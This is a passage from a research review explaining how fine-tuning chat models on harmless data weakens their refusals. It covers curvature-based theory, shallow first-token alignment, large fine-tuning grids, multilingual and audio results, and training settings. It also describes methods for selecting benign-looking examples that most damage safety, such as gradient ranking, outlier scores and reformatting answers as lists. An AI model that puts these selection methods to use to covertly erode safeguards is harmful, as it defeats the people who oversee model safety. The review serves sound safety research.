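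- $F$ is large in only a few directions, which form the sensitive subspace.
- The fine-tuning gradient $g$ starts out with almost no component in that subspace.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path toward the subspace. In symbols, if $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, then $Hg$ has a substantial component there.

Springer and colleagues treat training as a smooth path, where $t$ is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. Near the start,

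$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3)$$

The $-t\,g$ term has no component in the sensitive subspace, so the drift into it comes from the $Hg$ term and grows like $t^2$. Damage depends on the square of the drift, so it should grow like $t^4$.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Let $s$ affect safety and $w$ affect only the new task, with both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be

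$$L(s, w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - w)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(s - w)^2$$

At the start, the gradient with respect to $(s, w)$ is $(0, -1)$, so a step with learning rate 0.1 raises $w$ to 0.1 and leaves $s$ at 0. Safety looks unaffected. But raising $s$ toward $w$ would now reduce the loss, so the next two steps lead to $(0.01, 0.18)$ and then $(0.027, 0.245)$. Training ends at $s = w = 1$. Early on, $s$ is about $t^2/2$, so damage proportional to $s^2$ grows like $t^4$, and doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

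There is no movement along $s$ at the start here, so blocking it then would do nothing. A defense that removes the sensitive component from each update would have to do so throughout training and track the sensitive directions if they rotate.

The general proof of the $t^4$ law has a gap. Its lower bound on damage subtracts an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small (ten times larger at $t = 0.1$, before constants). The bound can therefore fall below zero in the period it is meant to describe. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its damage is exactly quadratic. The proof doesn't establish $t^4$ growth in real models, though it may well occur there.

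The experiments test only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues confirmed in two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, that the sensitivity of safe answers was concentrated in a few directions. They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, which measures how much of the resulting weight change lies in those directions.

In the runs that trained all the weights, the score separated three ordinary datasets from openly harmful data and from collections of bad medical and financial advice. It did not clearly flag 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected by gradient matching. Training on these raised Llama's average harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.70, while training on 100 random Alpaca examples raised it to 1.76. A warning would have been most useful for the selected examples, because they were the only one of the four more damaging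 datasets likely to look harmless to a careful reader.

With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues did not test the $t^4$ law or measure the curvature term, which they considered too computationally demanding. They describe some loss of alignment as unavoidable, but Llama's harmfulness score after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or arithmetic was 1.10, slightly below its starting point.

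In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) question whether there are separate safety directions to avoid. In five open models, they took the main directions in which alignment or safety training had changed the weights. Updates from math training and from harmful training overlapped with these directions to the same extent. Keeping only the part of an update along these directions preserved more of its effect than keeping the part along an equal number of random directions, whether the effect was better math or more harm. Removing these directions from an update trained on a mixture of math and harmful examples reduced harmfulness and math ability together.

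This makes the second condition harder to believe, though it doesn't refute Springer and colleagues, who define their directions differently and don't need them to matter only for safety. If the weights that matter most for refusals also matter for ordinary tasks, an ordinary update will probably overlap with them from the first step. Damage would then start immediately and wouldn't depend on curvature.

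Guo and colleagues also measured sensitivity with a Fisher matrix, estimated from the gradients of refusals. After training on 100 harmless examples, the model's sensitivity in part of its last layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusals and only about 1.2-fold for science questions. They argue that this increased sensitivity makes refusals fragile, but it could equally be a symptom of weaker refusals. Gradients on a refusal are small while the model is confident in refusing and grow as that confidence falls, so the measure would rise whenever refusals weakened, whatever the cause.

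### Why the first few tokens matter

Whether a chat model refuses or answers depends in large part on how its reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize." They then started the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot." The base model had no safety training, yet its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

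Given the opening words of a refusal, the base model could already predict how the rest usually goes. Alignment training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making those opening words likely, and it seems to do so. When Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base models token by token on harmful answers, the models' predictions differed most over the first few tokens. If an aligned model gets past those tokens without refusing, it will often go on to give a harmful answer.

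Training on whole refusals acts mainly on their openings. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how predictable the remaining words are once a refusal has begun. If a model gives the correct token probability $p$, the loss pushes on the model's raw score for that token with strength $1 - p$. An opening word with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, while a later word with a probability of 0.9 gets only 0.1.

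Lyu and colleagues prove that if every later token has a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, the gradient of the model's predictions at those positions is at most a constant times $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. But in the two Llama base models they measured, later tokens reached probabilities of only about 0.5, and at that level the bound is too loose to rule anything out. They treat the measurements as support for a weaker version of the idea. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason: early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive gradients from many parts of the loss.

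Fine-tuning on harmless data also produces the largest gradients at the start of the response. Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned to begin ordinary replies with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples in SAMSum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, go straight to the summary. The aligned model assigns low probability to such openings, which is why the gradients there are large. Qi and colleagues suggest that the resulting large updates also change how the model begins refusals.

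The timing fits this account. In the first ten steps of fine-tuning on SAMSum, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1%, and it reached 25.5% after more than 600 steps. Damage that grows like $t^4$ should start slowly, so it could match this pattern only if the whole slow phase fell within those first ten steps.

Qi and colleagues then tested whether protecting the opening protects refusals. They added a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions for the first five tokens, and they also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, which engineers call warm-up. These are the attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat after each kind of training:

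| Training data | Standard | Warm-up only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

For openly harmful examples, the penalty prevents most of the damage, which is good evidence that the damage comes from changes to the first tokens of the reply. The evidence is less clear for the two harmless datasets, where warm-up alone prevents most of the damage. On the summaries, the penalty has almost no effect without warm-up. Oversized early training steps seem to be the main problem there, but whether they do their damage specifically at the start of the reply remains open.

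Extending alignment beyond the start of a reply also helped. Qi and colleagues trained the model further on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and after standard training on the summaries, the attack success rate was only 2.1%. Extra safety examples probably don't explain this by themselves, because Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 256 extra ordinary refusals, and training on 100 harmless examples still broke its safety behavior.

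Later papers mostly agree that refusals depend on a few tokens, but disagree about which tokens matter and what to do about them. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) identifies 50 words and word parts on which an aligned Qwen model and its base version differ most when answering harmful questions, and proposes protecting them during fine-tuning. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes training a model to assess a request and state a decision before it replies, which moves the largest changes from the opening words to the area around the decision. Lyu and colleagues doubt that depth alone is enough, because at every point in a reply, a model tends to continue what it has begun.

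Guo and colleagues found that starting the reply with a refusal phrase cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% for one fine-tuned model, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% for another. They infer that fine-tuning on harmless data had left the models' knowledge of harm intact. But similar phrases also work on base models that never had safety training, so this is weak evidence about what survived fine-tuning.

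### From theory to real models

The first-order formula alone shows that harmless content does not guarantee that fine-tuning will preserve refusals. An example's gradient depends on the model's current weights as well as the text, so the same example can weaken refusals in one model but not in another. A filter that reads only the text cannot detect this difference.

It is much harder to show that damage must occur or to predict how large it will be. On the smooth path that Springer and colleagues analyze, the learning rate affects only how fast the model moves along the path. Making ten of several hundred steps smaller should therefore hardly matter, but in the runs on dialogue summaries it prevented most of the damage without making the summaries worse. Much of the harm in those runs must have come from the size of individual steps, which the smooth-path analysis leaves out.

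The choice of which weights to train can matter even more. Guo and colleagues found that training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. When they used LoRA on the same examples, at a higher learning rate, the attack success rate after training was 2.4%. A forecast based only on the dataset would be the same for both runs.

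## Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless datasets

Fine-tuning a chat model on everyday data, with no harmful intent, can leave its refusals almost as reliable as before or make it answer most harmful requests. The best-known early evidence is from 2023, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7B-Chat with its developer's recommended settings. They trained each model for one pass through Alpaca and, separately, one pass through Dolly, a similar collection of instructions and answers. They also connected Llama to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about pictures.

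They tested each model before and after fine-tuning on 330 harmful requests in eleven categories, drawn from the developers' lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5.

| Model | Training data | Average score, before and after | Replies scoring 5, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 1.29 → 2.47 | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 1.25 → 2.11 | 4.5% → 23.9% |
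| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 1.05 → 1.79 | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 1.05 → 1.61 | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 1.05 → 1.95 | 0% → 18.8% |

Refusals weakened in all five cases, though much less than after training on openly harmful data. Five passes through 100 harmful examples raised the share of replies scoring 5 to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama. In both models, malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the more vulnerable categories. Qi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have covered those subjects less well, but they couldn't rule out a bias in the pretraining data.

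### How often refusals weaken

Both of those models are now old, and five runs are too few to show how common the problem is. Cao and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026. They used LoRA to train each of seven chat models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, on five harmless datasets, using 1,600 examples per run and three random seeds. They counted refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

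| Training data | Content | Runs with weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Everyday instructions | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | Everyday instructions | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

Compliance rose by a median of 22 points after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly and 15 points after fine-tuning on Code-Alpaca. The three exceptions for GSM8K were all runs of OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Compliance in the other six models changed by only a few points after training on the same arithmetic problems. The amount a dataset weakens refusals can therefore depend heavily on the model.

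Fine-tuning also weakened safety behavior more in some models than in others. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 34% to 59% after training on the three instruction datasets. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to between 13% and 22%. Ministral-8B, which already complied with 24.3%, reached 91.7% in its worst run. Gemma-3-12B crossed the 10-point threshold in only four of its fifteen runs.

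Refusals weakened in 57 of the 105 runs, but that isn't an estimate of how often this happens to paying customers, because the rate depends on the mix of datasets. Refusals weakened in 54 of the 63 runs on instruction datasets and 3 of the 42 runs on the other two. A grid like this can show that current models lose safety behavior by accident, and how often that happens for a given kind of data and training method. It can't show which of the 1,600 examples were responsible, because the model trains on all of them together. It also can't show how much damage someone could do deliberately, since nobody was trying to make the damage worse.

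Companies often fine-tune for a narrower purpose, and keep whichever version does the job best. Vishnubhotla and colleagues imitated this by training four models on tasks with checkable answers and selecting the most accurate version of each. They then gave the models 1,840 unsafe requests and had Llama Guard label the replies. These are the shares it labeled unsafe:

| Model | Before | After arithmetic (GSM8K) | After science questions with reasoning |
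|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% |

Most of these changes are small, and the two large ones, both for Qwen3-4B, are improvements. That model started out much less safe than the others, so it had more room to improve, but the experiment doesn't show why either kind of training helped. The results agree with Cao and colleagues' finding that training on a narrow task is usually less damaging than training on general instructions.

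A provider's safeguards can hide the effect of fine-tuning data on a hosted model. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Dolly and on Alpaca through OpenAI's service, and the resulting models fulfilled fewer unsafe requests on average than the original. The service's log shows that OpenAI checked each finished model against its usage policies, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that it applied other safeguards too. But when the model trained on Dolly did comply with requests for hate speech, some of its answers were worse than the original's. They included a death threat and a crude sexual insult, neither of which the original had produced in the researchers' tests.

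### Other languages and spoken requests

Most experiments train and test models only in English. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) started with 1,000 harmless English questions and answers that a Gemini model had written in the style of Dolly. They checked by hand that none touched on safety, then had the set translated into eight other languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Irish and Portuguese. They trained six small models on each version, two each from the Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, with three seeds. They tested each model on SORRY-Bench, a list of 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics, both in English and in the language of its training data.

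In the most striking case, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many unsafe requests in Portuguese after training on the Portuguese data as it had before. Training on the English data hardly changed its behavior in English, and training in other languages generally made it comply with fewer unsafe requests in English. A developer who trained this model on Portuguese data and tested it only in English would probably have missed the problem.

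Ratios like this can make the damage in other languages look worse than it is, because most of the models started with lower compliance rates outside English. When the smaller Gemma-3-1B was trained and tested in English, its compliance rate roughly doubled, from 30.2% to 65.5%. In Portuguese it more than tripled, from 17.7% to 60.3%. But the rise in percentage points was only slightly larger in Portuguese (43 against 35), and the final rate was lower.

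Two other results should be read with caution. Qwen3-0.6B complied with far fewer unsafe requests after most of its fine-tuning runs. When it was trained and tested in Hindi, its compliance rate fell from 42.3% to 4.8%. But it also became less willing to answer harmless English requests, which suggests that the model had deteriorated rather than become safer. The Irish results may partly reflect translation errors, since native speakers judged 17% of the sampled Irish translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

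A test on written English could also miss the damage when questions are spoken. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, studied models that take spoken questions. In these models, an encoder turns the sound into representations that a language model processes. The encoder stays frozen during fine-tuning, so any loss of refusals must come from changes in the language model.

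They trained three such models on random portions of a set of harmless spoken questions. They tested the models on synthesized speech versions of AdvBench, a standard list of 520 harmful instructions. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Before | A quarter of the data | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 32.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
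| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 12.3% | 11.0% |

Audio Flamingo 3 lost more of its refusals with each increase in data. Kimi-Audio's refusal rate barely changed up to half of the data, then fell by 30 points between half and three quarters. Chance could account for much of that drop, since Cao and colleagues saw differences of up to 26 points between random seeds in text models.

This work is better known for an 87% attack success rate, but Roh and colleagues obtained that figure by training Kimi-Audio on the quarter of the samples closest in meaning to harmful requests, so it does not measure accidental loss of safety behavior. Training on a random quarter produced the 5.4% in the table.

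They also compared speech with text by training models on the same selected samples in both forms. Audio Flamingo 3's attack success rate rose to 20.2% after training on the recordings and fell to 2.1% after training on the transcripts. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was higher after training on the transcripts (16.4%) than on the recordings (9.4%). The same words can therefore make a model more or less safe depending on whether it is trained on them as speech or text.

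### Are poor training settings to blame?

Some of the variation comes from how developers run the training. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss of safety is often caused by poorly chosen settings rather than an unavoidable conflict between safety and new skills. They varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the batch size and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before taking a step and so works much like a larger batch.

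After training on Dolly with ordinary settings, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 16.0% on AdvBench, as measured by a phrase search. The best settings found lowered the rate to 4.6%. They also raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of how well it follows instructions, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10, so the safety improvement didn't come from learning less. For Alpaca, better settings lowered the attack success rate from 18.5% to 8.1% but also slightly lowered the MT-Bench score.

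A rough calculation shows why these settings matter so much. At each step, the AdamW optimizer moves each weight by at most about the learning rate $\eta$. Training on $N$ examples for $E$ passes with batch size $B$ takes $NE/B$ steps, so no weight can move much further than

$$\eta \times \frac{NE}{B}$$

One pass through 50,000 examples with the settings recommended for Llama-2, $\eta = 0.00002$ and $B = 128$, takes about 391 steps, and the limit is about 0.008. Raising the learning rate to 0.00005 and cutting the batch size to 16 gives 3,125 steps and a limit of about 0.16, 20 times as large. Qi and colleagues tried the higher learning rate with batches of 16, 32 and 64, and found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety.

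Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of an aligned model. As they increased the noise, refusals disappeared while the model's general ability declined only slowly. They take this as evidence that refusals hold only within a fairly narrow region of weights, often called a safety basin, and that large steps can carry a model out of it. This evidence is indirect because training doesn't move weights at random.

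This explanation accounts for much of the damage but not all of it. Qi and colleagues used the recommended settings for the results in their table, and Llama's refusals still weakened. Careful tuning also left much harmful output in the other models that Kim and colleagues trained on Dolly. The attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi-3. On WildJailbreak, whose harmful requests are worded to get around refusals, the carefully tuned Llama model still had a rate of 48.9%, compared with 57.5% under ordinary settings. These comparisons don't include the original models, so some of the remaining failures may have been there before fine-tuning.

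The better settings may also have made the models more cautious in general. The tuned version of Llama answered 74.8% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 80.5% for the ordinary version, and the other two models showed a similar drop.

Hawkins and colleagues tested gentler settings directly. LoRA multiplies its add-on by a scaling factor before adding it to the original weights, and they reduced this factor from 8 to 2. These are the compliance rates for Gemma-3-1B:

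| Trained and tested in | Before | Factor of 2 | Factor of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% |
| Portuguese | 17.7% | 42.5% | 60.3% |
| Hindi | 16.6% | 43.3% | 42.0% |

The smaller factor prevented about three fifths of the rise in English and two fifths in Portuguese, but none of it in Hindi. Gentler training is worth trying, but a developer can't count on it to preserve refusals.

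Some datasets also do more damage than others under the same training settings, so settings can't explain the difference. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca and on arithmetic with identical settings, and only Alpaca weakened the model's refusals. Kim and colleagues found a similar contrast between instruction datasets. Training Llama-2 on 15,000 or 50,000 examples from ORCA, whose answers contain detailed explanations, left its attack success rate at 0.2% or below.

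### Number of passes and size of the update

Studies differ on whether more passes over the fine-tuning data make a model more harmful. Fraser and colleagues found that harmful compliance kept rising or stayed high over five passes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful output generally rose in the first pass or two and then declined, except in their smallest model. Qi and colleagues saw no consistent increase with more passes and suggest that overfitting eventually makes a model worse at giving harmful answers too.

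The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues found that the damage appeared early and remained at a learning rate of 0.00005, but at a lower rate, further training reduced the attack success rate from 15.6% to 8.6%. In the runs by Cao and colleagues where refusals weakened, harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after an eighth of the training steps. Stopping early is therefore unreliable protection, and in some runs it would leave the model at its least safe.

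Training all the weights usually does more damage than LoRA. When Cao and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on the three instruction datasets, all 18 runs weakened refusals, and compliance reached 41% to 84%. With LoRA, compliance was 23% to 59% for the same models and datasets. Kim and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 3.7% for Llama-2 with LoRA and 16.0% with ordinary full training.

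Two studies together suggest that the damage depends on the direction of a model's change as well as its size. Kim and colleagues found that attack success rates rose with the distance between the old weights and the new ones. Hawkins and colleagues measured changes in the models' internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. English data produced the largest shift in five of their six models, often with little change in compliance, and in both Llama models the smallest shifts went with the largest increases in compliance. These results don't contradict Kim's, because distance between weights and change in representations are different quantities.

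### Answers, prompts and tests

Even Alpaca, the most consistently damaging dataset in Cao and colleagues' grid, doesn't always do much harm. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary training on a cleaned version of it largely preserved refusals in three small models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Cao and colleagues' runs, the original Alpaca data raised that model's compliance to at least 34%. The two experiments differ in data, training and test, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

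The style of the answers is a plausible cause, since most of the damage disappeared in a control experiment by Fraser and colleagues when a model trained on its own answers instead. Answers that include reasoning may also be safer to train on. When Roh and colleagues trained two of their audio models on such answers, attack success rates rose less on AdvBench and fell on a second test. In their examples, a model starts to comply, identifies the harm in its reasoning, and then stops complying.

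Chat software wraps each request in a template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning had its clearest effect on the model's internal state at the last of these markers. In models with weakened refusals, the probe still detected nearly all harmful requests at the end of the request itself, but missed a median of 39% of them at the last marker. The model still holds the information that a request is harmful, but that information has less influence on the state from which the reply begins.

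That may be why a simple instruction can bring refusals back. Roh and colleagues gave the most damaged version of each audio model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) telling it to refuse harmful requests, and attack success rates on AdvBench fell to nearly zero. A developer who tests a model with such a prompt but deploys it without one could badly overestimate its safety. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same system prompt before and after training on each dataset.

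The result can also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a word other than the most likely one. The fine-tuned Llama models that Fraser and colleagues tested were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference.

The choice of test requests can determine whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, it gave harmful replies much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench. But it gave them more often than the original on 500 requests from the BeaverTails collection, which the researchers had chosen because the harmful intent was unmistakable.

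## Experiments with selected or reworded harmless examples

Fine-tuning on a dataset such as Alpaca can weaken a model's refusals, and a small share of the examples may cause most of this effect. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tried to identify those examples. They used a keyword search to remove openly harmful entries from Alpaca and Dolly, ranked the remaining examples by how closely they resembled ten harmful ones, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100.

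### Ranking by resemblance to harmful examples

For one ranking, they recorded the model's internal state (its representation) at the end of each harmless answer and picked the examples whose states were closest to those at the end of the harmful answers.

The other ranking used gradients and needed a second reference set, in which the same ten harmful requests received refusals. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient of a harmless example $z$, scaled to a fixed length, and let $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the average gradients of the harmful answers and the refusals. The score is

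$$s(z) = g(z) \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z) \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

The first-order formula predicts that one training step on a high-scoring $z$ will make the harmful answers more probable relative to the refusals. The gradients use only the first ten tokens of each answer, because those tokens usually determine whether the model refuses.

Without the refusals, the ranking failed to identify the examples that weakened safety more. When He and colleagues ranked Dolly by similarity to the harmful answers alone, fine-tuning on the 100 highest-ranked examples gave an attack success rate of 4.9%, compared with 47.9% for the 100 lowest-ranked. With the refusals included, the rates were 53.3% and 17.5%, respectively.

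He and colleagues suspect a confounding factor, and a model with two weights illustrates what it could be. Suppose the first weight affects how well the model fits any reply to these requests, and the second affects how much it prefers harmful answers to refusals, so that $g_{\text{harm}} = (1, 1)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (1, -1)$. An example with gradient $(0.8, 0.6)$ has an inner product of 1.4 with $g_{\text{harm}}$, while an example with gradient $(0, 1)$ has an inner product of 1. The full score subtracts the inner product with $g_{\text{safe}}$. The first example also makes refusals slightly more probable, so its full score is $1.4 - 0.2 = 1.2$. The second makes refusals less probable, so its full score is $1 - (-1) = 2$.

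The table gives attack success rates averaged over five runs. A reply counted as a success only if GPT-3.5 gave it the top harmfulness score of 5.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 selected by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 selected by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole dataset, one pass | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the best harmless selections from Alpaca did about as much damage. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a paper on tracing and filtering damaging data, attributes the figure of more than 70% to selection by gradients, but it came from selection by representations.

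The selected examples also made other models less safe. He et al. trained Llama-3-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples they had selected using Llama-2's representations, and its attack success rate reached 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random examples. The gap was smaller for Gemma-7B, whose rates were 49.3% and 34.2%.

The gradient ranking depended heavily on the topic and number of reference examples. When the ten harmful examples were about hate speech instead of illegal activities, the rate for Alpaca fell from 66.5% to 40.2%. In a separate test, using five reference examples instead of ten reduced the rate from 54.8% to 17.1%.

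### Lists, arithmetic and short answers

Many of the selected examples had a recognizable format. When the gradient method used the illegal-activity references, 45 of the 100 Alpaca examples it ranked highest asked for a list. When it used the hate-speech references, 32 of the top 100 were math or unit-conversion questions.

He et al. then tested the formats directly, without using either ranking. Training on 100 random list examples from Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and 100 random math examples gave 56.3%. They also reformatted the answers in the ordinary random examples as lists, which raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%, although the requests and the substance of the answers stayed the same.

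This fits the idea that refusals depend on the first few tokens. A model that has learned to begin with "1." is less likely to begin with "I cannot." Testing on AdvBench may have exaggerated the effect, since many of its requests are for instructions or plans, which people often write as numbered lists.

Fine-tuning on arithmetic does not always weaken refusals. He et al. trained Llama-2 on 100 random GSM8K problems and measured an attack success rate of 41.0%, whereas Cao et al. found that GSM8K rarely weakened refusals in newer models. Cao et al. trained LoRA add-ons, while He et al. trained all the weights in small batches and saw much less damage from GSM8K when they raised the batch size to 50.

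Some GSM8K problems weakened safety much more than others. Fine-tuning on the 100 problems with the highest gradient scores gave an attack success rate of 53.4%, compared with 19.4% for the lowest 100. Accuracy on new arithmetic problems was similar, at 21.0% and 19.2%, so learning more arithmetic does not explain the difference in safety. Ranking by representation produced the reverse order on this dataset, with attack success rates of 18.3% for the top 100 and 47.3% for the bottom 100.

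Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, selected examples without any harmful references. They looked for outliers, which they defined by self-influence, the inner product of an example's gradient with itself:

$$g(z) \cdot g(z) = \|g(z)\|^2$$

This score measures how strongly training on an example changes the model, whatever the direction of the change. More than 90% of the examples selected with it had very short answers. Training on these examples made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, but its replies also became very short, sometimes a single word, which limited the harm it could do. Guan and colleagues therefore adjusted the score to favor longer answers.

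They trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on each selection and had GPT-4 score its replies to 330 harmful requests. The average score before training was 1.18.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 100 outliers, adjusted for length | 3.47 | 3.71 |
| 100 selected by He and colleagues' method | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |

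Openly harmful examples gave 3.55. These figures also confirm He and colleagues' main result in a similar setup. Guan and colleagues selected their outliers with the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, but the same outliers also weakened refusals in the 13- and 70-billion-weight versions and in four models from other families or generations.

### Do the rankings hold up?

Even if the top 100 examples in a ranking are damaging, the ranking may be a poor guide to the rest of the dataset. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested entire rankings. From each ranking, they took five groups of 1,000 examples, ranging from the top to the bottom, and trained a separate model on each group. If the ranking measures risk, attack success rates should fall steadily from the top group to the bottom one.

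They compared the earlier rankings with their own score, which estimates whether a training step on an example moves the model toward a copy trained on openly harmful data or toward a copy trained to be safer. The table shows some of the results.

| Ranking | Model and data | Top | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He, gradient | Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 56.6% | 50.4% | 35.6% | 22.2% | 16.9% |
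| He, gradient | Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| Guan, outliers | Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 77.3% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 56.4% | 38.9% |
| Guan, outliers | Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 2.9% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 25.8% |
| Wang | Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Wang | Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The gradient ranking from He and colleagues gave the right order in one of six cases across three models and two datasets, and the outlier ranking did so in none. Wang and colleagues computed their score with two harmful datasets, and it gave the right order in ten of twelve cases. Some harmless examples seem to be consistently riskier than others, but the earlier methods don't reliably find them in newer models.

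Unlike the original experiments, Wang and colleagues' test used LoRA and ten times as many examples. Guan and colleagues had found that the damage peaks at 50 to 100 selected examples and then declines. These differences may help explain why the attack success rate in the new test was only 3.6% when Llama-2 was fine-tuned on the top outliers from Alpaca.

The dataset the examples come from also matters. Zhang and colleagues reran He and colleagues' gradient method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 examples. Examples selected from Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 28.5% on the DirectHarm4 test, barely above the 26.3% for random examples. Those selected from Dolly gave 75.8%, compared with 21.5% for random ones.

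Zhang and colleagues also ranked the examples by Llama Guard's estimate of how likely each was to be unsafe. For Llama-3-8B and Dolly, the 1,000 examples rated most likely to be unsafe gave a rate of 82.5%, and the 1,000 rated least likely gave 66.8%, still well above the 37.0% for random examples. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by He and colleagues, the bottom of the ranking did more damage than the top when they left out the refusals. One possible explanation is that both ends of a ranking contain unusually uniform examples, such as answers of one length or format, and that uniformity itself weakens refusals, but neither experiment tested this.

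The selection studies also disagree about what damaging examples look like. He and colleagues found that they included lists and math, while the unadjusted outlier score tended to select very short answers. Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions with longer answers were riskier. A simple rule about format would therefore be a poor way to choose which examples to remove.

### Harmless requests that a model refuses

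Aligned models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they are worded like harmful ones. Training a model to answer these requests teaches it to answer where it would have refused, as openly harmful training data does. *Safety Offset Learning* tests whether this training also makes the model answer harmful requests.

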